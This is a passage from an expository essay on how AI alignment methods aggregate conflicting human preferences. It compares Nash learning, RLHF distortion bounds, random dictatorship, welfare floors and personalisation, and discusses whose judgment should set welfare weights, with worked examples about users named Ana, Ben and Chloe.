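Both players have the same policies to choose from, so neither has an advantage, and $\pi^*$ at least ties with every other policy. A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to solve this game directly. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers approximate the solution by training a model against its own earlier versions, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

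Voting theorists have known this solution since the 1960s and call it a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that it suits language models well. If one response beats every other head to head, the lottery always selects it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this is the only case in which the solution is a single response.

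In the running example, B beats A by 50.3% to 49.7%, so Nash learning always selects B. B also beats the one-word answers (75%) and the book-length answers (83%), so adding either to the list doesn't change its choice. Pooled training, however, switched to A when the list included book-length answers. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result of Nash learning either, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

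The lottery mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank three tones from best to worst. Ana's order is formal, friendly, humorous. Ben's is friendly, humorous, formal, and Chloe's is humorous, formal, friendly. Formal then beats friendly, friendly beats humorous, and humorous beats formal, each by two votes to one. Nash learning uses each tone a third of the time.

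The result of Nash learning can depend on how strongly people feel, even though they report only which response they prefer. Suppose medium-length answers, C, are worth 2 to Ana and 0.8 each to Ben and Chloe. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, B beats C by two votes to one and Nash learning selects B. If choices are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, Ben and Chloe often pick C because they only slightly prefer B, while Ana rarely picks B. C then wins 59% of comparisons with B and 55% with A, so Nash learning selects C. As in pooled training, the strength of people's preferences affects the result through how consistently they choose the response they prefer.

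The result can also be sensitive to small changes. With only A and B on the list, making everyone's differences in utility 4% smaller would give A the majority, and the assistant would switch from always following B to always following A. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows a similar sensitivity to the mix of two language groups among users. A slightly different mix can change the lottery's probabilities even if the majority still prefers the same option in every pair.

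### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge training methods by their distortion. For a given population, we divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations:

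$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

A distortion of 2 means that the method may give people only half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same precision, $\beta$. They then prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

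$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many possible responses. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.53, and unlimited users don't reduce it.

The proof relies on a case where one very good response sits among mediocre ones. For example, let $\beta = 5$, with 10% of people getting a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from all others. The remaining 90% get 0 from the special response and 0.044 from each of the others. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 44.5% of the time. Overall, it is picked half the time, so every comparison between any two responses splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.1, against about 0.04 for each of the others, but the labels don't show which response it is, and if the list is long, a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

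More comparisons per person could help, because someone who keeps picking the same response over every alternative reveals a strong preference for it. But the bound still applies to pooled training, Nash learning, and any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head contest.

Nash learning reaches the bound exactly. The proof encloses the curved Bradley–Terry function between straight lines. The curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is $L = 1/4$, and its average slope between 0 and $\beta$ is $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$, which is smaller. For utilities between 0 and 1, it follows that

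$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,\big[L \times \text{average utility of } y \;-\; \ell \times \text{average utility of } z\big]$$

Let $y$ come from the Nash policy and $z$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy at least ties with every opponent, so the left side can't be negative, and neither can the right. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and this ratio is the formula above.

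RLHF has worse guarantees than Nash learning, and so does Direct Preference Optimization, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. If nothing keeps the system close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, roughly double Nash learning's.

| Precision ($\beta$) | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF, free to leave the starting model |
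|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If the system must stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning's stays the same. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never gives. Because the trained system must stay close to that model, the choice in practice is between two other responses, X and Y. At $\beta = 5$, let 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from Y and 0 from the other two, while everyone else gets 1 from the popular response, 0.2 from X and 0 from Y. Against the popular response, Y wins 3.1% of the time and X wins 3.0%, so Y gets the higher reward. But X's average utility is 0.195 and Y's is only 0.025. People would pick X over Y 71% of the time, but the data contain too few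 direct comparisons between them to change which gets the higher reward. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no limit.

It is now less clear how far this counts against ordinary RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues find that, without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They expect only moderate losses unless the mismatch is extreme. Many developers collect comparisons of their own model's outputs, which should keep the mismatch small at first.

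All these results assume that everyone's utility is measured on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues point out that their model assumes less than earlier work on distortion, which gave everyone the same total or the same range of utility. Their model allows someone to care very little about every response. But it uses the same $\beta$ for everyone, so, as in pooled training, it treats people who choose equally consistently as having the same amount at stake. Suppose the 10% in the hidden-response example have ten times as much at stake as we assumed, and choose with a tenth of the precision. Their labels would be the same, but the special response would be worth 25 times as much as the others instead of 2.5 times.

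The ratio also changes with the scale in the running example. If we divide all the utilities by 3 and set $\beta$ to 3, everyone chooses as before and the assumptions hold. Nash learning selects B, and A's average utility is 1.5 times B's, which is within the limit of 1.66. If Ana's units are worth half as much as Ben's, Nash learning selects the best policy, because that policy is now B. The ratio also depends on the zero point, since adding 1 to each of the original utilities reduces it from 1.5 to 1.2. A low distortion is therefore reassuring only if we already accept the scale.

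### Letting a randomly drawn person decide

In a random dictatorship, the developer gives each person a fixed chance of being drawn, collects everyone's preferences, draws one person and follows that person's wishes. The developer can draw once for the whole system or again for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can also match the draw's average effect on each person, exactly or as closely as we like, because the randomness in the model's responses replaces the draw.

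With equal chances, Ana, Ben and Chloe get policy A a third of the time and policy B two thirds of the time. Ana's expected utility is 1, and Ben's and Chloe's are 2/3 each.

The method is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting what they want. Ana's report matters only if the developer draws her, and then she gets whatever she asked for, so she has no reason to exaggerate. She would have a reason if the developer instead added up how strongly people said they felt. The method is strategyproof for any fixed chances of being drawn, and Ana doesn't need to know what they are. Someone still has to set those chances, and making them equal is a decision to give people an equal say.

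The lottery can lose nearly all the welfare that a better policy would have achieved. Suppose Ana shares the assistant with 99 people like Ben. Policy A is worth 10,000 to Ana because it includes a warning about a drug she takes, and policy B is worth 1 to each of the others, so A produces a total of 10,000 and B produces 99. The lottery follows A only 1% of the time, so its expected total is 198, about 2% of what A produces. Tossing a coin between A and B would give about 5,050. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with a strong enough minority and a weakly opposed majority, every random dictatorship can perform this badly, whatever chances the developer sets, unless only one person's welfare counts.

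They also report that this pattern generally doesn't arise in the four datasets they analysed, where the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. That is encouraging, but their estimates can't be used to distinguish strong preferences from consistent choices, so a minority with extreme stakes could be hard to detect.

A random dictatorship can also waste welfare, and we can show this without comparing one person's welfare with another's. If medium-length answers (C) are available, everyone prefers them to the lottery between A and B. C gives Ana 2 instead of an expected 1, and gives Ben and Chloe 0.8 each instead of an expected 0.67. The lottery never selects C because it is nobody's favourite.

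### Why every efficient policy implies weights

Each policy the assistant could follow produces a list of everyone's expected utilities. Because the assistant can randomise between any two policies, every weighted average of two achievable lists is also achievable. The achievable lists therefore form a convex set, which has no dents or holes.

Now take an efficient policy, $\pi^*$, which no other policy can improve on for one person without harming another, and consider all the lists that would be better for everyone. They form a convex set too, and none of them is achievable. A standard theorem tells us that we can always fit a flat surface between two convex sets that don't overlap. This surface touches the achievable set at $\pi^*$, which is why mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane. Its slope gives weights $w_i$ such that

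$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi) \quad\text{for every achievable policy } \pi$$

where $U_i(\pi)$ is person $i$'s expected utility. The lists that are better for everyone continue without limit in every upward direction, so no weight can be negative. At least one is positive.

So every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, whatever method produced it. In the example with A, B and C, we can calculate the weights that each policy implies.

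| What the assistant does | Ana's weight, with Ben's and Chloe's at 1 |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1.6 or more |
| Sometimes A, sometimes C | 1.6 |
| Always C | Between 0.2 and 1.6 |
| Sometimes C, sometimes B | 0.2 |
| Always B | 0.2 or less |
| Sometimes A, sometimes B | None, because the policy is inefficient |

When Nash learning selects C, that choice implies a weight for Ana between 0.2 and 1.6. If people choose more decisively and the method selects B, the implied weight is at most 0.2, even if nobody's welfare has changed.

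A developer who ignores the weights over many decisions can make everyone worse off, even if the weights can only be calculated afterwards. For a single decision, a critic might fairly object that such weights have no ethical meaning, since nobody used them to decide anything.

Suppose the assistant always follows B on length, which implies a weight for Ana of at most 0.2. On tone, it follows Ana's preference, so she gains 1 while Ben and Chloe each lose 1, which implies a weight of at least 2. Each choice is efficient on its own. But if the assistant switched to C on length and to Ben and Chloe's preference on tone, Ana would gain 2 and lose 1, while Ben and Chloe would each lose 0.2 and gain 1. All three would be better off. If utilities add up across questions, the assistant can rule out such missed gains only by choosing on every question as if the same weights applied.

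This doesn't show which weights to use. A fair procedure may also be worth some inefficiency. For example, a developer could reasonably choose a lottery that everyone accepts over an efficient policy whose weights nobody can defend.

### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

Some developers may care less about exact weights than about making sure that the system doesn't seriously harm anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose welfare floors for this purpose. The developer maximises a weighted sum of utilities but requires each person's expected utility to stay at or above a minimum, $b_i$. They prove that the best policy also maximises

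$$\sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)\,U_i(\pi)$$

where the extra weight $\eta_i$ can be positive only for people who are exactly at their floor.

If A and B are the only options and everyone has equal weight, the assistant follows A. If we require that Ben and Chloe each get at least 0.2, the assistant follows B 20% of the time, and the total falls from 3 to 2.8. This policy also maximizes a weighted sum with weights of 1 for Ana and 1.5 each for Ben and Chloe, so the floor has given Ben and Chloe an extra weight of 0.5 each. The developer didn't choose that number, which depends on how much Ana loses when the assistant follows B. If A were worth 6 to her, the same floor would imply an extra weight of 2 each.

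Some floors don't require comparing welfare between people. For example, we can use each person's utilities, measured on their own scale, to check that nobody does worse than they would if the assistant chose at random. In this example, only one policy meets that requirement. Ana needs A at least half the time, and Ben and Chloe need B at least half the time, so the assistant has to toss a coin. With more options or more questions, several policies usually meet the floors, and the developer still needs weights to choose among them.

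Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on the annotators in Community Alignment. The floors removed the worst losses, but higher floors lowered average welfare more, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard for the system to satisfy. The size of that drop depends on the common scale the researchers used to measure welfare, and so does any judgment about whether the protection is worth it.

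### A separate model for each user

Personalisation can remove the conflict. If the assistant gives Ana long answers and gives Ben and Chloe short ones, their utilities are 3, 1 and 1, and each gets their best available result. This arrangement maximises the weighted sum of utilities for any positive weights, so nobody needs to know whose gain is larger. For the length of a private answer, this is much better than looking for the correct weight.

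A developer rarely has enough data to train a whole model on one person. The methods that Halpern and colleagues review use a handful of comparisons to estimate a few numbers for each user, such as how much that user values each of several shared reward components, and then adjust a common model to fit those numbers. New users have no history, so the developer has to give them a default, and choosing one default for many different people again raises the question of how much weight each person should get.

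Groups are a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, so a user can count as both a nurse and a beginner. The algorithm keeps a lottery over responses for each group, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user's single comparison. In every group, the resulting policy approaches the distortion limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to people's preferences, grouping can't improve on the general limit.

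They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. They measured welfare by ratings they had held back, and so assumed that a point on the rating scale is worth the same to everyone. People within a group may disagree but still share one policy, and the developer decides in advance which groups to protect.

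Coffee suits personalisation because Ana's cup doesn't affect Ben, but many of the things people ask an assistant to do affect others. Suppose Ana's assistant reserves several appointments at a clinic so that she can choose later. Ana gains 1 from this, and Ben loses 2 because he has to wait. A model trained only to satisfy Ana will do it, and so gives Ben's loss a weight of 0 unless Ana happens to care about him. If Ben's assistant does the same to Ana, each of them gains 1 and loses 2, so both are worse off than if neither assistant had done it. To prevent this, the developer has to decide how much weight each assistant should give to other people's losses. Here, a weight of more than 1/2 would be enough.

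Rules about what every assistant must refuse raise the same question, since they set one policy for everyone, including people who have never used an assistant. Halpern and colleagues add that personal models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and report that some researchers want to limit personalisation for this reason. A limit that protects public debate but leaves Ana somewhat less satisfied also trades off her welfare against other people's, and her feedback can't determine how much those people should count.

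## Can evidence of the weights people use show which weights are right?

Evidence of the weights people use can't by itself show which weights are right. Suppose a survey confirms that people in Ana's new town give newcomers' welfare half weight. To conclude that an assistant should give Ana a weight of 1/2, we need a further premise, such as that the town is entitled to decide this, or that its residents are good judges of what newcomers are owed. A larger survey wouldn't supply that premise. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

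The weights people use may be better evidence of the right conversion factor than of the right priority weight. If there is a fact about how much Ana gains compared with Ben, people who know them both can give evidence about it. How much priority her welfare deserves is an ethical question that knowing her well doesn't settle. An inferred combined weight mixes the two, so a developer who defers to a weight of 1/2 may not know whether they are accepting a judgment about how much Ana gains or about how much priority she deserves.

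### What the annotators were there to do

The missing premise depends on whether the annotators were extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence or exercising authority, the roles that Coyne distinguishes.

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a weight of 1/2 inferred from their labels shows only how well they copied that judgment. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A weight inferred from those contractors' labels would largely reflect the researchers' own view, so it could hardly count as independent support for that view.

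If annotators' judgments are evidence, they may be evidence of the community's views or of a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the first case, the weight of 1/2 is an estimate of what the town thinks, and disagreement among residents is part of the finding, so Coyne recommends recording percentages instead of majority verdicts. In the second case, the developer should look for people who are well placed to know the fact, including the people at risk, who often foresee harms that outsiders miss.

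If annotators exercise authority, the developer has a reason to use the weight they choose because they chose it, even if the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by them. Most inferred weights lack this authority because nobody decided on them. An annotator who picks the shorter of two answers doesn't know that the choice will help determine how much a person's welfare counts. A developer who wants a binding decision about weights should ask for one openly. Coyne does something similar in one sample instruction, asking annotators, as representatives of the community, how they would weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

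Coyne thinks annotators' judgments should not be treated as evidence of the right answer on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Which priority weights are right seems to be such a question, although someone who believes in objective moral facts would say that there is a standard. If Coyne is right, a developer must either take responsibility for the weights or let a representative group set them. Doing one while claiming to do the other is worse than either. For example, a company that says the public chose its weights, but drops annotators who disagree with its staff, keeps control of the weights while appearing to hand over responsibility for them.

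### Reasons to defer

The democratic argument is that a few employees of a company shouldn't decide how much everyone else counts. Conitzer and colleagues add that people are more likely to accept a system if they had a say in it. These are good reasons to let the public decide, but they support decisions people make knowingly, and people usually haven't knowingly chosen the weights inferred from their feedback.

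Even a real vote on weights would give the losers less reason to accept the result than most votes do. Coyne notes that people who lose under majority rule have a reason to comply partly because they may win on other issues. A vote to halve Ana's weight would reduce her influence on all the other issues too, so she couldn't expect to make up the loss later.

A different argument relies on combining many people's judgments. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that a majority vote can be much more reliable than a single judge. Suppose there is a right answer to whether Ana's weight should be above 2/3, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. A majority of three judges is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each judge has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and 2%.

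The argument works only if judges are better than chance and don't share the same errors. That is plausible when they are judging whether long answers matter a great deal to Ana, but much less so when they are judging what strangers are owed. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to challenge their reliability. If natural selection gave nearly everyone a bias towards their own group, asking more people would only measure that bias more precisely.

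The remaining argument for relying on the weights people use is that we have no better source. Philosophers disagree about priority weights at least as much as the public does. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, point out that a developer who builds in a favourite moral theory imposes it on people who may reject it. This seems right, but it only shows that people's judgments should be part of the evidence. Philosophers use such judgments too, and revise some when they find a good reason.

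A developer could try to do the same by correcting people's answers for known biases. Conitzer and colleagues worry that the "true" values behind the answers may not correspond to anything real, and that someone could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A developer who raises Ana's weight from 1/2 to 1 because the town is prejudiced may well be right, but the developer's argument about prejudice, not the survey, supports the new weight.

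### Prejudice, partiality and missing people

The Brahmin in Robbins's example, who rated himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable, would have given very consistent answers. A developer could accurately infer his weights from those answers and still have no reason to use them.

Some partiality cancels out when people's weights are averaged. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each give themselves a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, each person's average weight is 4/3. Partiality towards a group doesn't cancel unless the groups are the same size. If 90% of a town are established residents and 10% are newcomers, and each group counts its own members at 1 and the other group's at 1/2, the average weight is 0.95 for an established resident and 0.55 for a newcomer.

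| Whose welfare | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Established residents | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| Newcomers | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 |

Although the two groups are equally biased, a newcomer ends up with 58% of a resident's weight, low enough for B to win in the running example. Asking the newcomers doesn't always help either. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Ana, for example, may no longer ask for more after years of counting for half.

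Inferring the weights people use can reveal prejudice. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that annotators have too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle wins when two conflict. They propose ways to measure that freedom and apply them to two preference datasets to find which principles the annotators put first. A developer who infers a weight of 1/2 for newcomers' welfare can see that something needs fixing, but can't tell from this what the weight should be.

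People who give no feedback are harder to protect. Suppose Ana is six years old and can't label anything. The comparisons then come only from Ben and Chloe, who each pick B 73% of the time, and B gets the higher score however much A is worth to Ana. Her welfare affects the result only if Ben and Chloe care about it. The same is true of people who aren't born yet and adults whom the annotation company never recruits.

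Conitzer and colleagues discuss having others speak for children and animals, as well as citizens' assemblies, elected representatives and letting people delegate their say. But someone has to decide how many representatives to give those who can't take part. Future people may outvote everybody alive if they get seats in proportion to their numbers, but their welfare may hardly count if they get only one seat. The feedback we have comes from people alive today, and it would be odd to let them decide this just because only they can answer.

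### Who weighs the judges?

Suppose the developer puts these worries aside and asks three judges what weight Ana should get if Ben and Chloe each get 1. Dev says 0.4, Ella says 0.6 and Femi says 1.2. A wins if Ana's weight is above 2/3, so Dev and Ella favour B and Femi favours A.

A wins if the developer averages the three answers, which gives 0.73, but B wins if the developer takes the median, 0.6. The average also depends on whose weight we fix at 1. If we fix Ana's instead of Ben's, the judges' answers imply weights of 2.5, 1.67 and 0.83 for Ben. These average 1.67, which makes Ana's weight 0.6 relative to his, and B wins. So the developer has to choose how to combine the answers and how much each judge's answer counts.

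The obvious step is to ask the judges about that too. We'll keep to simple averages with Ben and Chloe at 1.

| Judge | Ana's weight | Share of the say for Dev, Ella and Femi | Ana's weight if we use those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.4 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 |
| Ella | 0.6 | One third each | 0.73 |
| Femi | 1.2 | One third each | 0.73 |

We now have three answers about how to combine the original answers, and we need weights to combine these three. If the judges have an equal say at this stage, Ana's weight is 0.66 and B wins. If they have an equal say at the previous stage instead, her weight is 0.73 and A wins. The winning policy therefore depends on the stage at which we treat the judges equally.

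We could go on to ask whose view should count about whose view should count, and so on. If each judge gives the same shares every time, the results converge. The statistician Morris DeGroot analysed this procedure in 1974. Ana's weight approaches 0.59, and Dev ends up with 62.5% of the say because he trusted himself more than the others trusted themselves, which is hardly evidence that he is a better judge. If he had given himself 100%, the result would have approached his own answer of 0.4.

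Coyne runs into the same regress when asking how a developer should resolve conflicts between values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Coyne answers that we can again ask whether designers, evidence or authority should settle the question, but someone then has to choose among those three. Conitzer and colleagues consider letting ethical principles "vote" on an assistant's outputs. They note that the principles could come from an earlier vote among people, but that vote also needs a rule.

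People's views can still be useful despite the regress. If the judges had said 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, any weighted average would have favoured B, so nobody would have needed to decide how much each judge counts. But when the judges disagree about the decision itself, the developer has to end the regress by imposing a rule that doesn't come from them. Giving each judge an equal say is a natural rule, but it's a moral choice, and a developer who can stipulate equality among judges could also stipulate it between Ana and Ben.

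### Equal weight, but of what?

If we stipulate equal weight for everyone, we don't have to infer priorities from anybody's prejudices. Robbins recommended equal weight in politics, and Lerner defended equal shares of income on the grounds of our ignorance. But "equal weight" has several possible meanings, which lead to different policies in the running example.

| What is equal | What the assistant does |
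|---|---|
| Votes | B, by two votes to one |
| Chances of being drawn to decide | A one third of the time, B two thirds |
| Ranges of utility, with only A and B on the list | B |
| Ranges of utility, with book-length answers added | A |
| Priority of welfare, if everyone's units are the same size | A |
| Priority of welfare, if Ana's units are worth half as much | B |

Equal priority for welfare is closest to the moral idea that nobody's happiness matters more than anyone else's. But it sets only $p_i$, so we still have to find or choose $c_i$.

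Equal weighting may also be the wrong aim. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether annotators should count equally, as voters do in a democracy, since some may be more experienced and some may merely repeat what others think. Annotators may also differ in how much they have at stake, not only in how reliable their judgments are. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on Broome's theory of fairness to argue that we should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that algorithms should sometimes do so by making random choices. For example, if Ana's claim is twice as strong as Ben's or Chloe's, a lottery could decide in Ana's favor half of the time. This seems fairer than an equal lottery if the claims really are unequal, but we would still need a way to establish that Ana's claim is twice as strong.

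Equal priority is still a sensible default, because anyone who wants Ana's welfare to count for half owes her a reason. The fact that most people here count her welfare for half isn't a reason, though the fact that she is already far better off than Ben might be.

### A choice behind a veil

A developer could instead ask people to choose a rule before they know whom it will benefit. This applies John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for society without knowing their own position in it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies the veil to AI and expects people behind it to choose different principles for a consumer product than for systems with public functions, such as those in healthcare. For advanced AI, he expects them to lean towards equality or priority for the worst-off.

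Weidinger and colleagues tested something like this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some positions in the group had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had plenty. Participants chose between these principles either before learning their own position (the veil condition) or after (the control condition). The other three players were computer programs, but participants were told this only in the fourth study.

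The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into about 72% in favour.

| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
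| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

Participants then received a new position at random and, knowing what it was, chose again. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but now stood to gain from maximising the harvest, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, of whom 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group kept their choice.

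Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. Among people behind the veil in study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave their explanations after choosing, so some may only have been describing the option they had picked. In study 5, the veil made people more likely to mention fairness without significantly changing what they chose.

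A more basic limit of the experiment as a source of welfare weights is that participants already had a common unit, because everyone's harvest was in trees and every tree raised a player's bonus. The veil doesn't supply a common unit for choosing between policies A and B. Like Harsanyi's imaginary chooser, someone who might turn out to be Ana or Ben has to compare Ana's welfare with Ben's before choosing. A chooser who accepts the utilities as comparable and has an equal chance of being any of the three people expects a utility of 1 from A and 2/3 from B, and so picks A. If Ana's units are worth half as much, the same chooser expects only 1/2 from A and picks B.

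The participants could choose between only two principles, and at least the first three studies recruited only UK residents. Participants also knew everything about themselves except their place in a game. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a 2018 paper on automated decisions, calls choice behind the veil "a purely imaginary condition". Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that critics have long doubted whether people can suspend their social identities.

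Even a perfect veil would only show what people choose, and we would still need a reason to think those choices are right. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can't conclusively settle the ethical question. One reason to think such choices are right is that a person who doesn't know their position can't favour themselves. This ethical argument about impartiality is why a choice behind the veil supports a weight better than an ordinary survey does.

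### Claims, roles and the reply from preferences

A rule can be impartial and still be hard to justify to the person who loses by it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that an AI system needs to be justified to everyone it affects. They reject two common accounts, on which a system should be aligned either with its users' intentions or with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They think both accounts fail to take this need seriously and give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They propose that a system should instead follow principles that come out of a fair process.

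On this view, even a perfectly measured weight of 1/2 for newcomers is not justified unless a fair process would support it, and newcomers could object that they never had a fair hearing. That objection explains what is wrong with the town's weight better than any complaint about the survey does. But we still need to know what makes a process fair, including how much say each party has in it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same difficulty about rules for balancing people's claims. Drawing a parallel with democracy, it proposes a fair process of social deliberation whose results people actively endorse. Here too, the regress ends at a moral commitment to let people take part as equals.

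*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites work in which deliberation simulated with language models still fell short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also notes that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called for actual discussion with the people affected.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and sometimes have no rate at which they would trade one value for another, such as honesty for loyalty to a friend. No single utility function then describes a person's preferences, so there is no $u_i$ to multiply by a weight. Labels also mix different kinds of judgment. An annotator who marks a response as more harmful is applying a standard of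 harm, and may not prefer the other response overall. Preferences can also be consistent but morally unacceptable. Adding up many people's preferences therefore need not measure their welfare or give a result they could accept.

Their alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. This works well in the clinic case, where Ana's and Ben's assistants each reserve extra appointments, which leaves both patients worse off. A rule of one appointment per patient benefits them both, so they can agree on it without comparing Ana's gain with Ben's.

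A defender of preferences can concede most of the criticism. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, people who favour the approach have pointed out that preferences change, can be antisocial and are hard to infer from behaviour. The defender can say that satisfying preferences is only a proxy for welfare, and that the preferences that matter are the ones people would have if rational and informed. Li describes both ideas. But nobody can observe ideal preferences directly, so a developer who estimates them has to decide which of Ana's actual preferences are mistakes.

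The best reply is that agreement doesn't remove the trade-offs. The people negotiating a standard have to care which standard they get, and if we ignore their preferences, someone else has to decide what is good for them. When every available rule leaves somebody worse off than another rule would, the negotiators must weigh one person's loss against another's gain. For example, if a clinic has one appointment left and both Ana and Ben need it, a rule such as "the more urgent case goes first" requires somebody to compare their needs.
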